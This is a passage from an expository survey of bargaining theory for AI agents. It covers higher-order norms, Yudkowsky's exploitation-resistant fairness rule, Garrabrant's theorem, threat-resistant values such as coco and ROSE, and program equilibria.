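Stastny and colleagues call rules of this kind *higher-order norms*, which they define as norms whose compliant policies are themselves norm-adaptive. An ordinary norm might require both players to go to Bach, whereas a higher-order norm governs how they move between Bach and Stravinsky when they start out at different concerts. Departing from that method can then count as a violation.

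For example, a higher-order norm could require both agents to draw evenly between the two concerts until they match, which would forbid Row's agent from favoring Bach. But the rule would be hard to enforce, because the agents match after too few draws to show whether one of them is biased. A coin that both agents can see would solve this problem, since neither would have to trust the other's draws.

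Agents can also hold different higher-order norms. One agent might think an even draw is fair, while another thinks the agents should compare how much each stands to lose. Stastny and colleagues' framework can describe such a disagreement but doesn't resolve it.

### Deliberating over axioms

Stastny and colleagues also propose training agents to deliberate together about which axioms to accept. They hope this would resolve the agents' initial disagreement, but left it for future work. In the joint project, the agents could start with scale invariance. If both accept it, they would only have to choose between independence of irrelevant alternatives (Nash) and individual monotonicity (Kalai-Smorodinsky).

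Even an unfinished deliberation could help by bringing the remaining options closer together, because each agent would then need to be more confident that the other will concede before holding out is worthwhile. When the choice is between the Kalai-Smorodinsky and Nash deals, player 1 can gain only an extra 1.2 by insisting and risks losing 6, so it has to be more than 83.3% sure that player 2 will concede. With the egalitarian deal as the alternative, the threshold was 71.4%. Player 2's threshold rises from 70% to 80%.

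The difficulty is that a capable agent can work out how much it would gain or lose from each axiom. Once player 1 sees that individual monotonicity is worth 1.2 to it, it has a reason to be convinced by the arguments for that axiom, or to pretend to be. Training that rewards agents for good deals could give them the same self-serving bias that people showed in the court-case experiments. An agent that changes its mind when it hears a better argument is also at a disadvantage against one that never does, as a flexible agent was in the concert game.

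## Can an agent tolerate other views of fairness without rewarding exaggerated claims?

An agent can also keep its own fairness principle and decide in advance how to treat partners that hold a different one. If it refuses every deal below its own standard, it gets nothing whenever a partner demands slightly more under a different principle. If it accepts whatever deal the partner's principle counts as fair, partners gain by adopting principles that favor them, as rigid agents did against flexible ones in the concert game. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a rule between these two.

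### Accepting less if the other side also gets less

Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013) uses a prisoner's dilemma that two agents play four times. In each round, both get 3 if they cooperate and 2 if they betray each other. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. The agents can read each other's source code, which lets them make binding agreements. If both cooperate in every round, their total payoffs are (12, 12), and if both betray in every round, they are (8, 8).

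Suppose the second agent insists on betraying in one round while the first cooperates in all four, which gives payoffs of (9, 14). The first agent would rather have 9 than 8, but Yudkowsky argues that it should refuse. If its code shows that it accepts 9, every agent that reads the code will offer it 9.

Suppose the second agent sincerely thinks that (11, 13) is fair, while the first thinks (12, 12) is. (The outcome (11, 13) is only illustrative, because with these payoffs the second agent can get at most 12.67 when the first gets 11.) If the first agent agrees to (11, 13), it gives its partners a reason to skew their ideas of fairness, since the second agent gets 13 instead of 12. But the first agent can safely agree to (10, 11), because the second agent then gets less than the 12 it would have had under the first agent's idea of fairness, and so gains nothing from its larger claim. The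 second agent can accept (10, 11) for the same reason, because by its own standard the first agent should have had 11 and gets only 10. Both still get more than 8.

The rule is to accept less than your fair share only if the other side also gets less than you think is fair for it. Yudkowsky suggests that each agent prepare a list of fallback deals, such as (100, 100), (98, 99) and (96, 98), with its own payoff first. Each deal is worse for both sides than the one before. The other agent prepares a list that starts from its own idea of fairness, and they settle where the lists meet. If the lists don't meet, both agents get their disagreement payoffs.

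In the joint project, suppose player 1 follows the Kalai-Smorodinsky principle and wants (7.2, 3.6), while player 2 follows the Nash principle and wants (6, 4.5). Player 2 will go below 4.5 only if player 1 gets less than 6, and player 1 will go below 7.2 only if player 2 gets less than 3.6. The best they can do is therefore just short of (6, 3.6). How far short depends on how steeply the lists descend. If each player requires the other to lose 0.1 for every 1 that it gives up itself, they settle where

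u1 = 6 − 0.1·(4.5 − u2) and u2 = 3.6 − 0.1·(7.2 − u1)

which gives (5.90, 3.47).

Both players would do better at (6.6, 4.05), the outcome of Anbarci and Yi's compromise procedure. But that procedure rewards player 1 for claiming more, since player 1 would get only 6 by naming the Nash principle. Yudkowsky's rule removes that reward, but both players then miss out on the improvement.

In a comment on the post, Stuart Armstrong suggested dropping the penalty, so that the players get exactly (6, 3.6). Each player's idea of fairness then determines only what the other player gets. Another commenter objected that this lets either player hurt the other without losing anything, because player 1 gets 6 whether it thinks player 2 deserves 3.6 or only 1. With the 10% penalty, switching to the harsher view would lower player 1's payoff from 5.90 to 5.60.

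### Refusing at random

Some negotiations end with a take-it-or-leave-it offer, which leaves no room for a list of fallback deals. Yudkowsky, in *Ultimatum Game* (2016), a page he edited for the website Arbital, handles this case by refusing some offers at random. Suppose the other side would get f from the deal you think is fair, but asks for a larger amount, x. You accept with a probability slightly below f/x, so its expected payoff is slightly below f however much it asks for.

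Take an ultimatum game over $10 in which the responder thinks $5 each is fair. A proposer who offers $4 keeps $6, so the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/6. For an offer of q dollars below $5, Arbital's formula for the probability is

(5 / (10 − q))^1.01

With an exponent of 1, the proposer would expect $5 whatever it offered. The slightly larger exponent makes its expected payoff fall as its offers get worse. The table compares this formula with people's acceptance rates in an experiment that Yudkowsky quotes.

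| Offer | Accepted under the formula | Proposer expects | Accepted by people | Proposer expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 83% | $4.99 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 71% | $4.98 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 62% | $4.98 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 55% | $4.97 | 20% | $1.80 |

In the joint project, a Nash-minded player 2 facing a demand for (7.2, 3.6) accepts with a probability just under 83.3% (6/7.2). The next table gives the expected payoffs under this rule and the two simpler ones.

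| Player 2's rule | Player 1 asks for 7.2 | Player 1 asks for 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse anything below 4.5 | 0, 0 | 6, 4.5 |
| Accept anything | 7.2, 3.6 | 6, 4.5 |
| Refuse at random | just under 6, about 3 | 6, 4.5 |

Only the middle rule rewards player 1 for asking for more. If player 1 sincerely believes in its demand and won't lower it, player 2 gets nothing under flat refusal but keeps about two thirds of its fair share under random refusal.

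Random refusal is still more wasteful than the lists of fallback deals, which gave player 2 about 3.47 and player 1 nearly the same payoff as random refusal does. A refusal destroys both players' payoffs, whereas a fallback deal can put most of the loss on one player. Agents that can agree on a smaller deal should therefore do so before resorting to random refusal.

A proposer can use the same idea against a stubborn responder. If the responder accepts nothing below $9, the proposer can offer $9 with at most 55% probability, which keeps the responder's expected payoff below $5.

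### How harsh should the refusals be?

People refuse low offers much more often than the formula does. *Ultimatum Game* suggests this may be because some responders are "doves" who accept nearly anything. Suppose you accept $3 offers 70% of the time and doves accept them 90% of the time. A proposer who keeps $7 then expects $4.90 from you and $6.30 from a dove. If the proposer can't tell who is who and more than one responder in 14 is a dove, offering $3 earns it more than $5 on average. You would have to refuse more often to bring that average back down to $5.

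The same thing happens in the joint project. If half of the agents in player 2's position always accept 3.6, the other half must cut their acceptance rate from 83.3% to 66.7% to keep player 1 from gaining by asking for 7.2. Their own expected payoff when they face this demand then drops from 3 to 2.4. If more than five sixths of the agents always accept, player 1 gains by asking for 7.2 even if the rest always refuse.

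Yudkowsky also points to an experiment by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) in which people accepted $2 far more often when they knew the rules didn't let the proposer offer more. This suggests that people refuse low offers partly because the proposer chose to make them, as we'd expect if refusals are meant to change how proposers behave.

### Garrabrant's theorem

Yudkowsky stated his rule informally, and *Cooperative Oracles* (Garrabrant, 2017) turns it into a theorem for any number of players. Garrabrant developed this work with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon.

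Each player i chooses a probability for each of its actions, and an outcome r lists every player's choice. Each player also has a "fair set" Fi of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited, though it may still be exploiting another player. The procedure keeps only the outcomes in every player's fair set, then picks one that is Pareto-optimal among them.

This works only if the sets overlap, so Garrabrant restricts what a fair set can be. For every outcome r, there must be a set fi(r) of choices that player i would find acceptable. This set can't be empty, and if it contains two choices, it must also contain every mixture of them. The map fi must also have a *closed graph*, which means that if a sequence of outcomes, each paired with an acceptable choice, approaches a limit, the limiting choice is acceptable at the limiting outcome. The fair set Fi is the set of outcomes r in which player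 i's own choice is in fi(r).

A player must always have some response that leaves it unexploited, whatever the others do. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can therefore count itself as exploited whenever it cooperates more often than its partner, because it can always cooperate less. The requirement rules out counting every betrayal by its partner as exploitation, even when the agent betrays too, because the agent would then have no acceptable response to a partner that betrays.

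The proof has two steps:

1. Combine the players' maps into a single map f(r) = f1(r) × … × fn(r). This map meets the conditions of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that some outcome r is in f(r). Every player's choice in that outcome is acceptable to that player, so r is in every fair set.
2. The set of all such outcomes is closed and bounded, so player 1's payoff reaches a maximum on it. Take the outcomes that reach this maximum, then the ones among them that are best for player 2, and so on. Any outcome that remains at the end is Pareto-optimal within the overlap.

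The second step only proves that a suitable outcome exists. The procedure itself can pick any Pareto-optimal outcome in the overlap.

### An example where both sides ask for more

Garrabrant illustrates the theorem with a prisoner's dilemma in which player 1 cooperates with probability p and player 2 with probability q. Player 1 gets 2q − p and player 2 gets 2p − q, so both get 1 if they always cooperate and 0 if they never do. If each player objects only to getting less than the other, the overlap contains the outcomes where p = q, and the best of these is full cooperation.

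In the second example, each player thinks it should have to cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates. This would give it 1.1 and the other player 0.8. Each is willing to accept less than 1.1, but for every 1 that it loses, it requires the other to fall 0.1 further below 0.8. For player 1 the condition is

0.8 − U2 ≥ 0.1·(1.1 − U1)

where U1 and U2 are the payoffs. Substituting the formulas for the payoffs gives p ≤ (40q + 23)/70, and player 2's condition is the same with p and q swapped. The best outcome that meets both conditions is p = q = 23/30. Both players get about 0.77, although full cooperation would have given them 1. Each asked for 10% more than an equal split and ended up with 23% less.

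To see how the rule affects incentives, suppose player 1 now considers equal payoffs fair, while player 2 still wants 1.1. Each still gets 0.77, which is 0.23 less than player 2 would get if it also accepted equality. If player 1 gave in completely, it would get 0.8 and player 2 would get 1.1. By holding to equality, player 1 gives up only 0.03 but reduces player 2's payoff by 0.33.

When both players ask for 1.1, a harsher penalty leaves them both with less. Without a penalty, each would get 0.8. If each required the other to lose 0.5 for every 1 it lost itself, each would get only 0.5.

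### Ties and bystanders

Garrabrant's third example shows that the procedure doesn't always choose between agreements. Player 1 again objects only to getting less than its partner, but player 2 always cooperates and considers any outcome in which it cooperates fair. Every value of p is then Pareto-optimal and acceptable to both. The payoffs range from (1, 1) to (2, −1), and the theorem doesn't determine which the players get. The same happens in the joint project if each player will accept the other's favorite principle, because both then accept the whole frontier between the two deals.

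In the comments, a reader suggested reapplying the players' ideas of fairness to the tied outcomes. Garrabrant replied that this breaks the proof. A player can normally rule out an outcome through its own actions, but not once the choice is restricted to a set of joint outcomes.

Even a bystander can disrupt the selection. Garrabrant's follow-up, also part of *Cooperative Oracles*, adds a third player that can't act but wants the other two to do badly, with a payoff of −U1 − U2. Any outcome that gives the first two players a higher combined payoff is worse for the third, so every outcome is Pareto-optimal, and the procedure could pick mutual betrayal. The follow-up generalizes the procedure to handle players that have preferences but no control.

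### What the rule costs and what it has to know

Some waste seems unavoidable, because Armstrong proved that no bargaining solution can always reach the frontier and also give players no reason to lie about their payoffs. Yudkowsky offered his solution in response to this proof. With the 10% penalty, the players in the joint project get about 11% and 14% less than in the compromise (6.6, 4.05), even if both are sincere.

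The loss grows as the principles get further apart. Suppose player 1 is utilitarian and demands (12, 0), while player 2 is egalitarian and wants (5.14, 5.14). Player 2 could accept 43% of the time, but it would get nothing. Yudkowsky claims that agents should be able to meet in the middle, except when one has a "completely skewed idea of fairness". The rule limits the loss when the agents' ideas of fairness are close, but it doesn't bring those ideas closer. Soto writes in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that he has seen no convincing argument that most superintelligent agents will converge on ideas of fairness that let them coordinate.

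An agent also needs to know the other side's payoffs. Suppose player 1 convinces player 2 that any payoff beyond 6 is nearly worthless to it, so that its preferred deal appears to be worth 6.2 to it instead of 7.2. The Nash deal stays at (6, 4.5), but player 2 now accepts the larger demand 96.8% of the time. This raises player 1's real expected payoff by almost a full unit, to 6.97. Agents would therefore lie about their payoffs instead of about their views of fairness.

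Outside options cause a similar problem. Yudkowsky imagines a seller of paperclips that responds to an unfairly low price by selling only half as many. If the buyer can get the other half from another seller at the same low price, the smaller sale doesn't hurt it, and it still gains from its low offer. So the agent has to work out the other side's final payoff, including what that side can get elsewhere.

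The rule doesn't define fairness either. Yudkowsky assumes a "magical" solution that picks the fair outcome. He also writes, on his page about the ultimatum game, that nobody has derived the rule from more basic principles of decision-making.

### The other side may not respond

Refusals can deter a partner only if it knows about them and takes them into account. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), DiGiovanni argues that we can't assume this. An agent that follows Yudkowsky's rule doesn't adjust its idea of fairness to its partner's demands, to avoid inviting larger ones. The partner can reason the same way and commit to a large demand without looking at the agent's rule. If player 1 has already committed to 7.2, player 2 loses 0.6 on average by refusing at random, without changing the demand.

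DiGiovanni accepts that the lists of fallback deals avoid conflict without rewarding larger demands if both agents agree to use them, but one agent may not want to. He imagines an AI called Friendly, which shares human values, and one called Clippy, which doesn't. Clippy is confident that Friendly will back down if there is no procedure for softening a disagreement. With such a procedure, Friendly would risk less by holding firm, so Clippy expects it to demand more and opts out. Friendly could promise not to raise its demand, but to make the promise believable it would have to prove what it would have demanded if Clippy had opted out.

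### Is "exploitation" the right thing to avoid?

DiGiovanni argues in *Taboo "equilibrium"* (2026) that saying an agent refuses a deal because it "doesn't want to be exploited" doesn't explain why refusing is a good idea. He thinks researchers should instead ask how the agent believes others will respond to each commitment it could make, and which commitment it expects to turn out best. If refusing is unlikely to influence anyone, calling the deal exploitative doesn't give the agent a reason to lose money by turning it down.

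In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin give an example where avoiding exploitation conflicts with doing well. Alice plays Chicken against a driver who can predict her. She gets −1 if she swerves while the other driver goes straight, and −10 if they crash. An ordinary opponent goes straight only if it predicts that she will swerve, so she plans never to swerve. Then she sees the other driver going straight, and realizes for the first time that some drivers are crazy and go straight whatever she does.

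If Alice thinks there is a 50% chance that her opponent is crazy, never swerving has an expected payoff of −5, while swerving when the other driver goes straight has an expected payoff of −1. Swerving is better whenever that chance is above 10%. But an ordinary driver can predict that she will reason this way, and go straight to make her swerve. To be unexploitable, she has to stick to her original plan of never swerving, even though she now expects a lower payoff from it. Macé and colleagues conclude that such a policy "unduly privileges avoiding exploitation".

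A defender of Yudkowsky's rule can reply by spelling out the consequences. Suppose that a fraction s of the agents that would demand 7.2 from an agent that always accepts will ask for 6 instead if they learn that player 2 refuses at random. The rest demand 7.2 regardless. Player 2 gets 3.6 by always accepting. By refusing at random, it gets

4.5·s + 3·(1 − s)

which is more than 3.6 if s is above 40%. Flat refusal gives it 4.5·s if it deters the same agents, so it beats always accepting only if s is above 80%. If the agents that keep demanding 7.2 also use fallback lists with the 10% penalty, player 2 gets 3.47 from them instead of 3, and s needs to be only about 13%.

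On this account, an agent that follows the rule "don't be exploited" is betting that s is high enough. DiGiovanni allows that a rule of thumb can capture something explicit models miss, but he wants a reason to trust it. People's habit of refusing low offers might be such a reason if it developed because refusing worked. But people often bargain with partners who know them or share their customs, and who can therefore expect a refusal. An AI agent that meets a stranger's agent once may face a much lower s, because s includes only opponents that learn the rule before they commit and are then willing to ask for less. An opponent that sincerely believes 7.2 is fair might know the rule and still not lower its demand.

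## Which fairness principles give an agent no reason to threaten?

Three of the four standard fairness principles measure each player's gain from the disagreement point. Under any of these three, an agent can benefit by making disagreement worse for the other side, even if it also makes disagreement worse for itself.

Suppose player 1 in the joint project can commit to filing a lawsuit if the talks fail. The lawsuit would lower player 1's payoff by 1 and player 2's by 3, so the disagreement point moves from (0, 0) to (−1, −3). The available deals stay the same.

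| Principle | Without the threat | With the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | (12, 0) | (12, 0) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (7.2, 3.6) | (7.84, 3.12) |
| Nash | (6, 4.5) | (7.5, 3.375) |
| Egalitarian | (5.14, 5.14) | (6.29, 4.29) |

Under the Nash principle, player 1 gains 1.5 by threatening a lawsuit that it never files. On this frontier, player 1's Nash payoff is 6 + (0.75·d1 − d2)/1.5, so a threat helps player 1 whenever carrying it out would hurt player 2 more than three quarters as much as it would hurt player 1. Under the egalitarian principle, a threat helps player 1 whenever carrying it out would hurt player 2 more than it would hurt player 1.

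Threats do not change the utilitarian outcome because its formula leaves out the disagreement point, but this also means the outcome does not reflect genuine alternatives. If player 2 could earn 2 by working with another company, player 2 would still get 0 under the utilitarian principle.

### Choosing the threats first

In 1953 Nash extended his theory to cover threats. Each player first chooses a threat, which it will carry out if they fail to agree. The payoffs from carrying out both threats become the disagreement point, and the Nash principle then determines the deal.

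Suppose player 2 also has a threat, which would lower player 2's payoff by 1 and player 1's by 4. The table shows the deal that results from each combination.

| | Player 2 makes no threat | Player 2 threatens |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 makes no threat | 6, 4.5 | 4.67, 5.5 |
| Player 1 threatens | 7.5, 3.375 | 6.17, 4.375 |

Each player does better by threatening, whatever the other does. When both threaten, the deal is almost the same as when neither does, but failing to agree now gives them −5 and −4 instead of 0 each. That matters if they hold different principles. With this disagreement point, a Nash-minded player 1 demands 6.17 and an egalitarian player 2 demands 5.57, which is more than the project can provide. (Surrogate goals, which give threats something else to aim at, are one proposal for limiting the damage.)

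Any change in the disagreement point that helps one player hurts the other, so their interests are directly opposed when they choose their threats. As a result, the equilibrium payoffs of Nash's game are unique. The game assumes that players will carry out threats they would rather abandon once talks have failed. Abreu and Pearce (2015) found in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* that enforcing threats is much less of a problem if the players interact repeatedly and can sign contracts.

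### The coco value

If the players can pay each other and each values money in proportion to its amount, the Nash, egalitarian and Kalai-Smorodinsky principles all split the gain over the disagreement point equally. If the joint project's payoffs were dollars, each player would get $6 of the $12 total, or $7 and $5 after player 1's threat. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, working paper 2011, journal version 2013) shows that the major solutions with variable threats also coincide in this setting. It calls their common answer the *cooperative-competitive value*, or *coco value*, and gives a direct formula for it.

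Let A and B be the tables of the two players' payoffs. The formula splits the game into two parts:

(A, B) = ((A + B)/2, (A + B)/2) + ((A − B)/2, (B − A)/2)

In the first part, both players get the average of their payoffs, so they want the same thing. The second part is a *zero-sum game*, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The coco value adds the best outcome of the first part to the *minmax value* of the second, which is the payoff each player can guarantee itself in that part.

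*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) illustrates this with two hot-dog vendors who each choose between the airport, which has 80 customers, and the beach, which has 200. Player 1 earns $3 per customer and player 2 earns $1. If they choose the same place, they share its customers equally.

| | Player 2 at the airport | Player 2 at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 at the airport | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
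| Player 1 at the beach | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

The highest average payoff is 340, when player 1 goes to the beach and player 2 to the airport. In the zero-sum part, player 1's payoffs are 40 and 20 at the airport, and 260 and 100 at the beach. Player 1 chooses the beach and player 2 responds by going there too, so the value is 100 for player 1 and −100 for player 2. Adding these values to 340 gives the coco value, (440, 240). To reach it, the vendors go to different places and player 1 pays player 2 $160 out of its $600.

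Not every threat works under this formula. Suppose player 1 can either leave both players with a payoff of 2 or reduce player 2's payoff to 0. If the reduction leaves player 1's payoff at 2, the coco value is (3, 1). If it lowers player 1's payoff by more than player 2's, the value stays at (2, 2).

However, threats that cost little and destroy a lot work extremely well. Suppose player 2 acquires a button that destroys $1,000 of player 1's money at no cost to itself. The zero-sum part shifts by $500, and the coco value becomes (−60, 740). Player 1 has to hand over everything it earns at the beach and $60 more. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, by the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor, traces the coco value to a contest in which each side maximizes its own payoff minus the other's, so hurting the other side by a dollar is as good as earning one.

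Kalai and Kalai accepted this because one of their axioms is that a player never benefits from losing an option. Suppose two neighbors share a lawn. If exactly one of them waters it, that neighbor gets 1 and the other gets 5. Otherwise both get 0. The coco value is (3, 3), so one waters and the other pays it 2. If neighbor 2's sprinkler breaks, the value is still (3, 3), because neighbor 1 can refuse to water. An arbitrator who then awarded (1, 5) would give each neighbor a reason to break its own sprinkler first. Kalai and Kalai proved that only the coco value satisfies this axiom and a few others, such as efficiency. *Cooperative strategic games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) gives a formula and axioms for a value that extends the coco value to more than two players.

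### The ROSE value

In 2022 Diffractor proposed a replacement that gives up this axiom to resist threats. A threat here means a button, like the vendor's, that players can press at no loss to themselves, alongside any other action, and that destroys the same amount whatever the other player does. Adding such buttons to a game should not change the result.

The new value is called ROSE, for "random-order surplus extraction". With two players who can pay each other, it works like this:

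1. One player has the *initiative*. It commits to a strategy, expecting the other to respond in whatever way earns the other most. It then pays the other just enough to choose the response with the highest total instead.
2. The other player guarantees the first player what it would get from step 1. In return, they switch to the best joint plan, and the second player keeps the rest.
3. The players swap roles, and each gets the average of its two results.

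Suppose player 1 has the initiative in the hot-dog game and commits to the beach. Player 2 would earn 100 by joining player 1 there and 80 at the airport, so player 1 pays player 2 20 to go to the airport. Player 1 ends up with 580 and player 2 with 100, which is the highest possible total. If player 2 has the initiative, it also commits to the beach. Player 1 would earn 300 by joining player 2 there and 240 at the airport, so player 2 pays player 1 60 to go to the airport and keeps 140. Player 1 then offers to swap places and pay player 2 140, which leaves player 1 with 540. The ROSE value is the average of these two outcomes, (560, 120).

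Player 1 gets T/2 + (S1 − S2)/2, where T is the highest total and S1 and S2 are the most that players 1 and 2 can each extract in step 1. Here T is 680, S1 is 580 and S2 is 140. Player 2's button doesn't change any of these numbers. Pressing it would lower both player 1's fallback and the total by $1,000, so player 2 could extract no more than before.

But ROSE gives player 2 only half of its coco value even when nobody has a button. Going to the beach is player 2's most profitable choice, not a threat, yet ROSE gives player 2 much less credit for agreeing to go elsewhere than the coco value does. A principle that resists threats can therefore give a player much less than the coco value would, even if that player has made no threats.

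Diffractor also extends the idea to bargaining without side payments. In the joint project, the result is halfway between each player's favorite efficient deal, (12, 0) and (4, 6), which gives (8, 3). Player 1's lawsuit doesn't change this. But player 2 still does better under the Nash principle, where it gets 3.375 even after the threat. It would prefer ROSE only if the lawsuit cost it more than 3.75.

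### What has been proved

Diffractor's strongest result covers games with two players, Alice and Bob, in which only Bob can act and Alice can only pay him. In these games, ROSE is the only value that meets five conditions:

- Both players get at least what they can guarantee themselves.
- Duplicate actions make no difference.
- The outcome is efficient.
- Bob never gains from losing an action.
- Destructive buttons make no difference.

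Bob then gets what he would earn by acting selfishly, and Alice gets the rest. When both players can act, Diffractor reports that ROSE still gives them the highest total, treats identical players equally and is unaffected by destructive buttons. Its outcome also changes only slightly when payoffs change slightly. A similar uniqueness proof exists for this case, but Diffractor is not entirely satisfied with its axioms.

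With more than two players, Diffractor's first version could leave a player with less than it could guarantee itself by acting alone. The final version prevents this by averaging over every order in which the players could take the initiative.

Diffractor expects, but has not proved, that in a two-player game, a player who earns more than the other in every outcome will also have the higher ROSE value. There is also no proof that a ROSE solution always exists for general games without side payments. Some bargaining problems have several ROSE solutions, so two agents that both follow ROSE could still insist on different deals. Diffractor suggests that the agents bargain again over which solution to use, with each round leaving less to disagree about.

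ROSE also fails to stop *conditional threats*, in which an agent ruins the other side's options except those that favor the agent. The agent can profit from these threats, but its profit is roughly proportional to what it gets for itself rather than to the harm it could do. If a new action would earn an agent $10 and cost the other side $100, the other side pays about $10 to prevent it. A later comment on the proposal claims that a different rule provably avoids the problem, but much of the work is unfinished.

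### Threats and outside options

A sensible agent should ignore the lawsuit but take account of a genuine offer from another company. Telling them apart is difficult. In a survey of bargaining models, Houba and Bolt use "threats" broadly to mean actions outside the negotiation room, which would include both.

The coco value rewards a threat in the same way as a better outside offer. In the example of the machine worth 60 to its seller and 100 to the buyer, each gains 20 if there are no other offers. If somebody else offers the seller 70, the seller gains 25 and the buyer 15. Kalai and Kalai show that each extra dollar an outside buyer offers above the seller's cost is worth 50 cents to the seller, until the outside offer exceeds what the original buyer would pay. A threat that makes disagreement a dollar worse for the buyer, at no cost to the seller, has the same effect.

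One way to tell a threat from an outside option is to ask whether the agent would take the action for its own benefit, even if it couldn't influence anyone by doing so. Under this test, a small change in the agent's payoff can cause a large change in the deal. Suppose that if the joint project falls through, player 1 can launch a rival product that would lower player 2's payoff by 3. If the launch would also lower player 1's own payoff by 1, it is a threat, and a Nash-minded player 2 that ignores threats still expects (6, 4.5). If it would instead raise player 1's payoff by 1, it is an outside option, the disagreement point is (1, −3), and the Nash deal is (8.5, 2.625). Player 1 therefore gains 2.5 by convincing player 2 that the launch would be profitable. Diffractor requires ROSE to change gradually partly to avoid jumps like this.

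The test can also give strange answers. If player 2's sprinkler is broken, player 1 would water the lawn for its own benefit, so refusing to water counts as a threat under ROSE, and the outcome is (1, 5). When both sprinklers work, the outcome is (3, 3), so a neighbor gains 2 by breaking its own sprinkler. A commenter on Diffractor's proposal raised a similar case, in which a baker has already made some bread and can only sell it, give it away or throw it away. Under ROSE, the baker gets one cent. If the baker negotiates before spending $1 on ingredients, the baker gets $1.01, a profit of one cent.

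Fairness can also depend on ownership. Kalai and Kalai accept that their value may seem unfair if player 1 owns the lawn and player 2 only enjoys looking at it, since player 1 would be watering its own grass and charging a neighbor for it. The payoffs are the same as on the shared lawn, so a rule that uses only payoffs can't treat the two cases differently. Another commenter pointed out that defending your house against a burglar has the form of a conditional threat, because it makes stealing worse for the burglar and doesn't affect the burglar's other choices. Few people would want a fairness principle under which burglars should ignore that threat.

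Two agents that refuse to give in to threats can still disagree about what counts as a threat. In Chicken, one driver can commit to going straight and say that the other's best response is to swerve. If the second driver says it will crash unless they take turns, the first can call that a threat, because crashing would hurt them both. The second can say the same about the first driver's commitment. If both ignore what they regard as threats, they crash.

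### When ignoring threats pays

Even a clear distinction between threats and outside options protects an agent only if the other side expects it to act on that distinction. Suppose player 2 intends to insist on (6, 4.5) despite the lawsuit. If player 1 makes the threat, it gets 7.5 if player 2 gives in and −1 if they fail to agree, compared with 6 if it makes no threat. Threatening is worthwhile if player 1 thinks the chance that player 2 will hold firm is below 17.6%.

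Once player 1 has committed to the lawsuit, player 2 gets 3.375 by giving in and −3 by holding firm. As with Yudkowsky's rule of refusing at random, holding firm is better only if it deters enough opponents. If it deters a share s of would-be threateners and the rest carry out their threats, player 2 expects 4.5·s − 3·(1 − s), which is better than always giving in only if s is above 85%. This threshold is much higher than the 40% for refusing at random because player 2 now gets −3 when a negotiation fails, instead of 0.

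## Does it help if agents can read each other's code?

Refusing unfair deals or ignoring threats deters the other side only if the other side knows what the agent will do. Software agents could in principle prove this by showing each other their code. Game theorists study this possibility using *program games*, in which each principal submits a program that takes the other side's program as input and returns an action in an ordinary game. A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither principal could do better by submitting a different one. In *Program equilibrium* (2013), van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge trace the idea to a 1988 paper by Howard.

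### Cooperating with a copy

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) showed that two players can cooperate this way in a prisoner's dilemma that they play only once. In one round of Yudkowsky's version, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both betray. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 5. Without programs, betraying earns more whatever the other player does. Suppose instead that both principals submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and betrays otherwise. The texts match, so both get 3. A principal that submits any other program faces betrayal and gets at most 2.

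The program compares texts rather than reacting to the other side's action. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) shows what can go wrong when each side commits to reacting to the other's action. Suppose two shops each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices fits both promises. If two players in the prisoner's dilemma each commit to matching the other's action, both cooperating and both betraying fit the commitments, so the commitments don't determine the outcome. Programs avoid both problems as long as each one returns a definite action for every program it could face.

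Comparing texts is brittle, because one extra space can make two otherwise identical programs betray each other. Two companies working separately would almost never write matching programs. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program's response to it and does the same. When two of these programs meet, each simulation starts another until one of them cooperates at random. The others copy that result, so both players cooperate. With ε at 1%, this takes an average of 100 runs. A program that always betrays gets 5 in 1% of cases and 2 in the rest, or 2.03 on average, which is less than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. Oesterheld's program resembles tit-for-tat, except that it copies a simulated move instead of the partner's last one.

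*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that Oesterheld's program also cooperates with some very different programs, which search for a proof that their partner will cooperate. But *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) points out that Oesterheld's programs can sustain fewer outcomes than text comparison can. With three players, each run also starts almost two new simulations on average, so the total number of simulations grows exponentially.

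All of this assumes that a program's text shows what it will do. The code of a large neural network doesn't reveal much about how it will negotiate. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) call program games an idealized framework but suggest that smart contracts on a blockchain could work similarly. So could national climate laws that take effect only if other countries' laws contain certain terms.

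### The folk theorem

Tennenholtz's method also works in many games besides the prisoner's dilemma. The program lists an action and a punishment for each player. If all the texts match, everyone takes the listed action. If one player's text differs, the others punish that player by doing their best to hold its payoff down. The most it can then get is called its *guaranteed minimum*. So any feasible outcome that gives every player at least its guaranteed minimum can be a program equilibrium. Results of this kind are called *folk theorems*. The best known are about repeated games, but programs make the same threats possible in a single round.

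Tennenholtz covered only outcomes that players can reach by randomizing independently, which leaves out some of the best ones. Suppose two players can each fight for a prize or give it up. A player who fights alone gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both fight, they get 2 each, and if neither does, they get nothing. If they randomize independently and are equally likely to fight, they can average at most 3.125 each, by fighting with probability 5/8. A shared coin flip to decide who fights would give each an average of 5.

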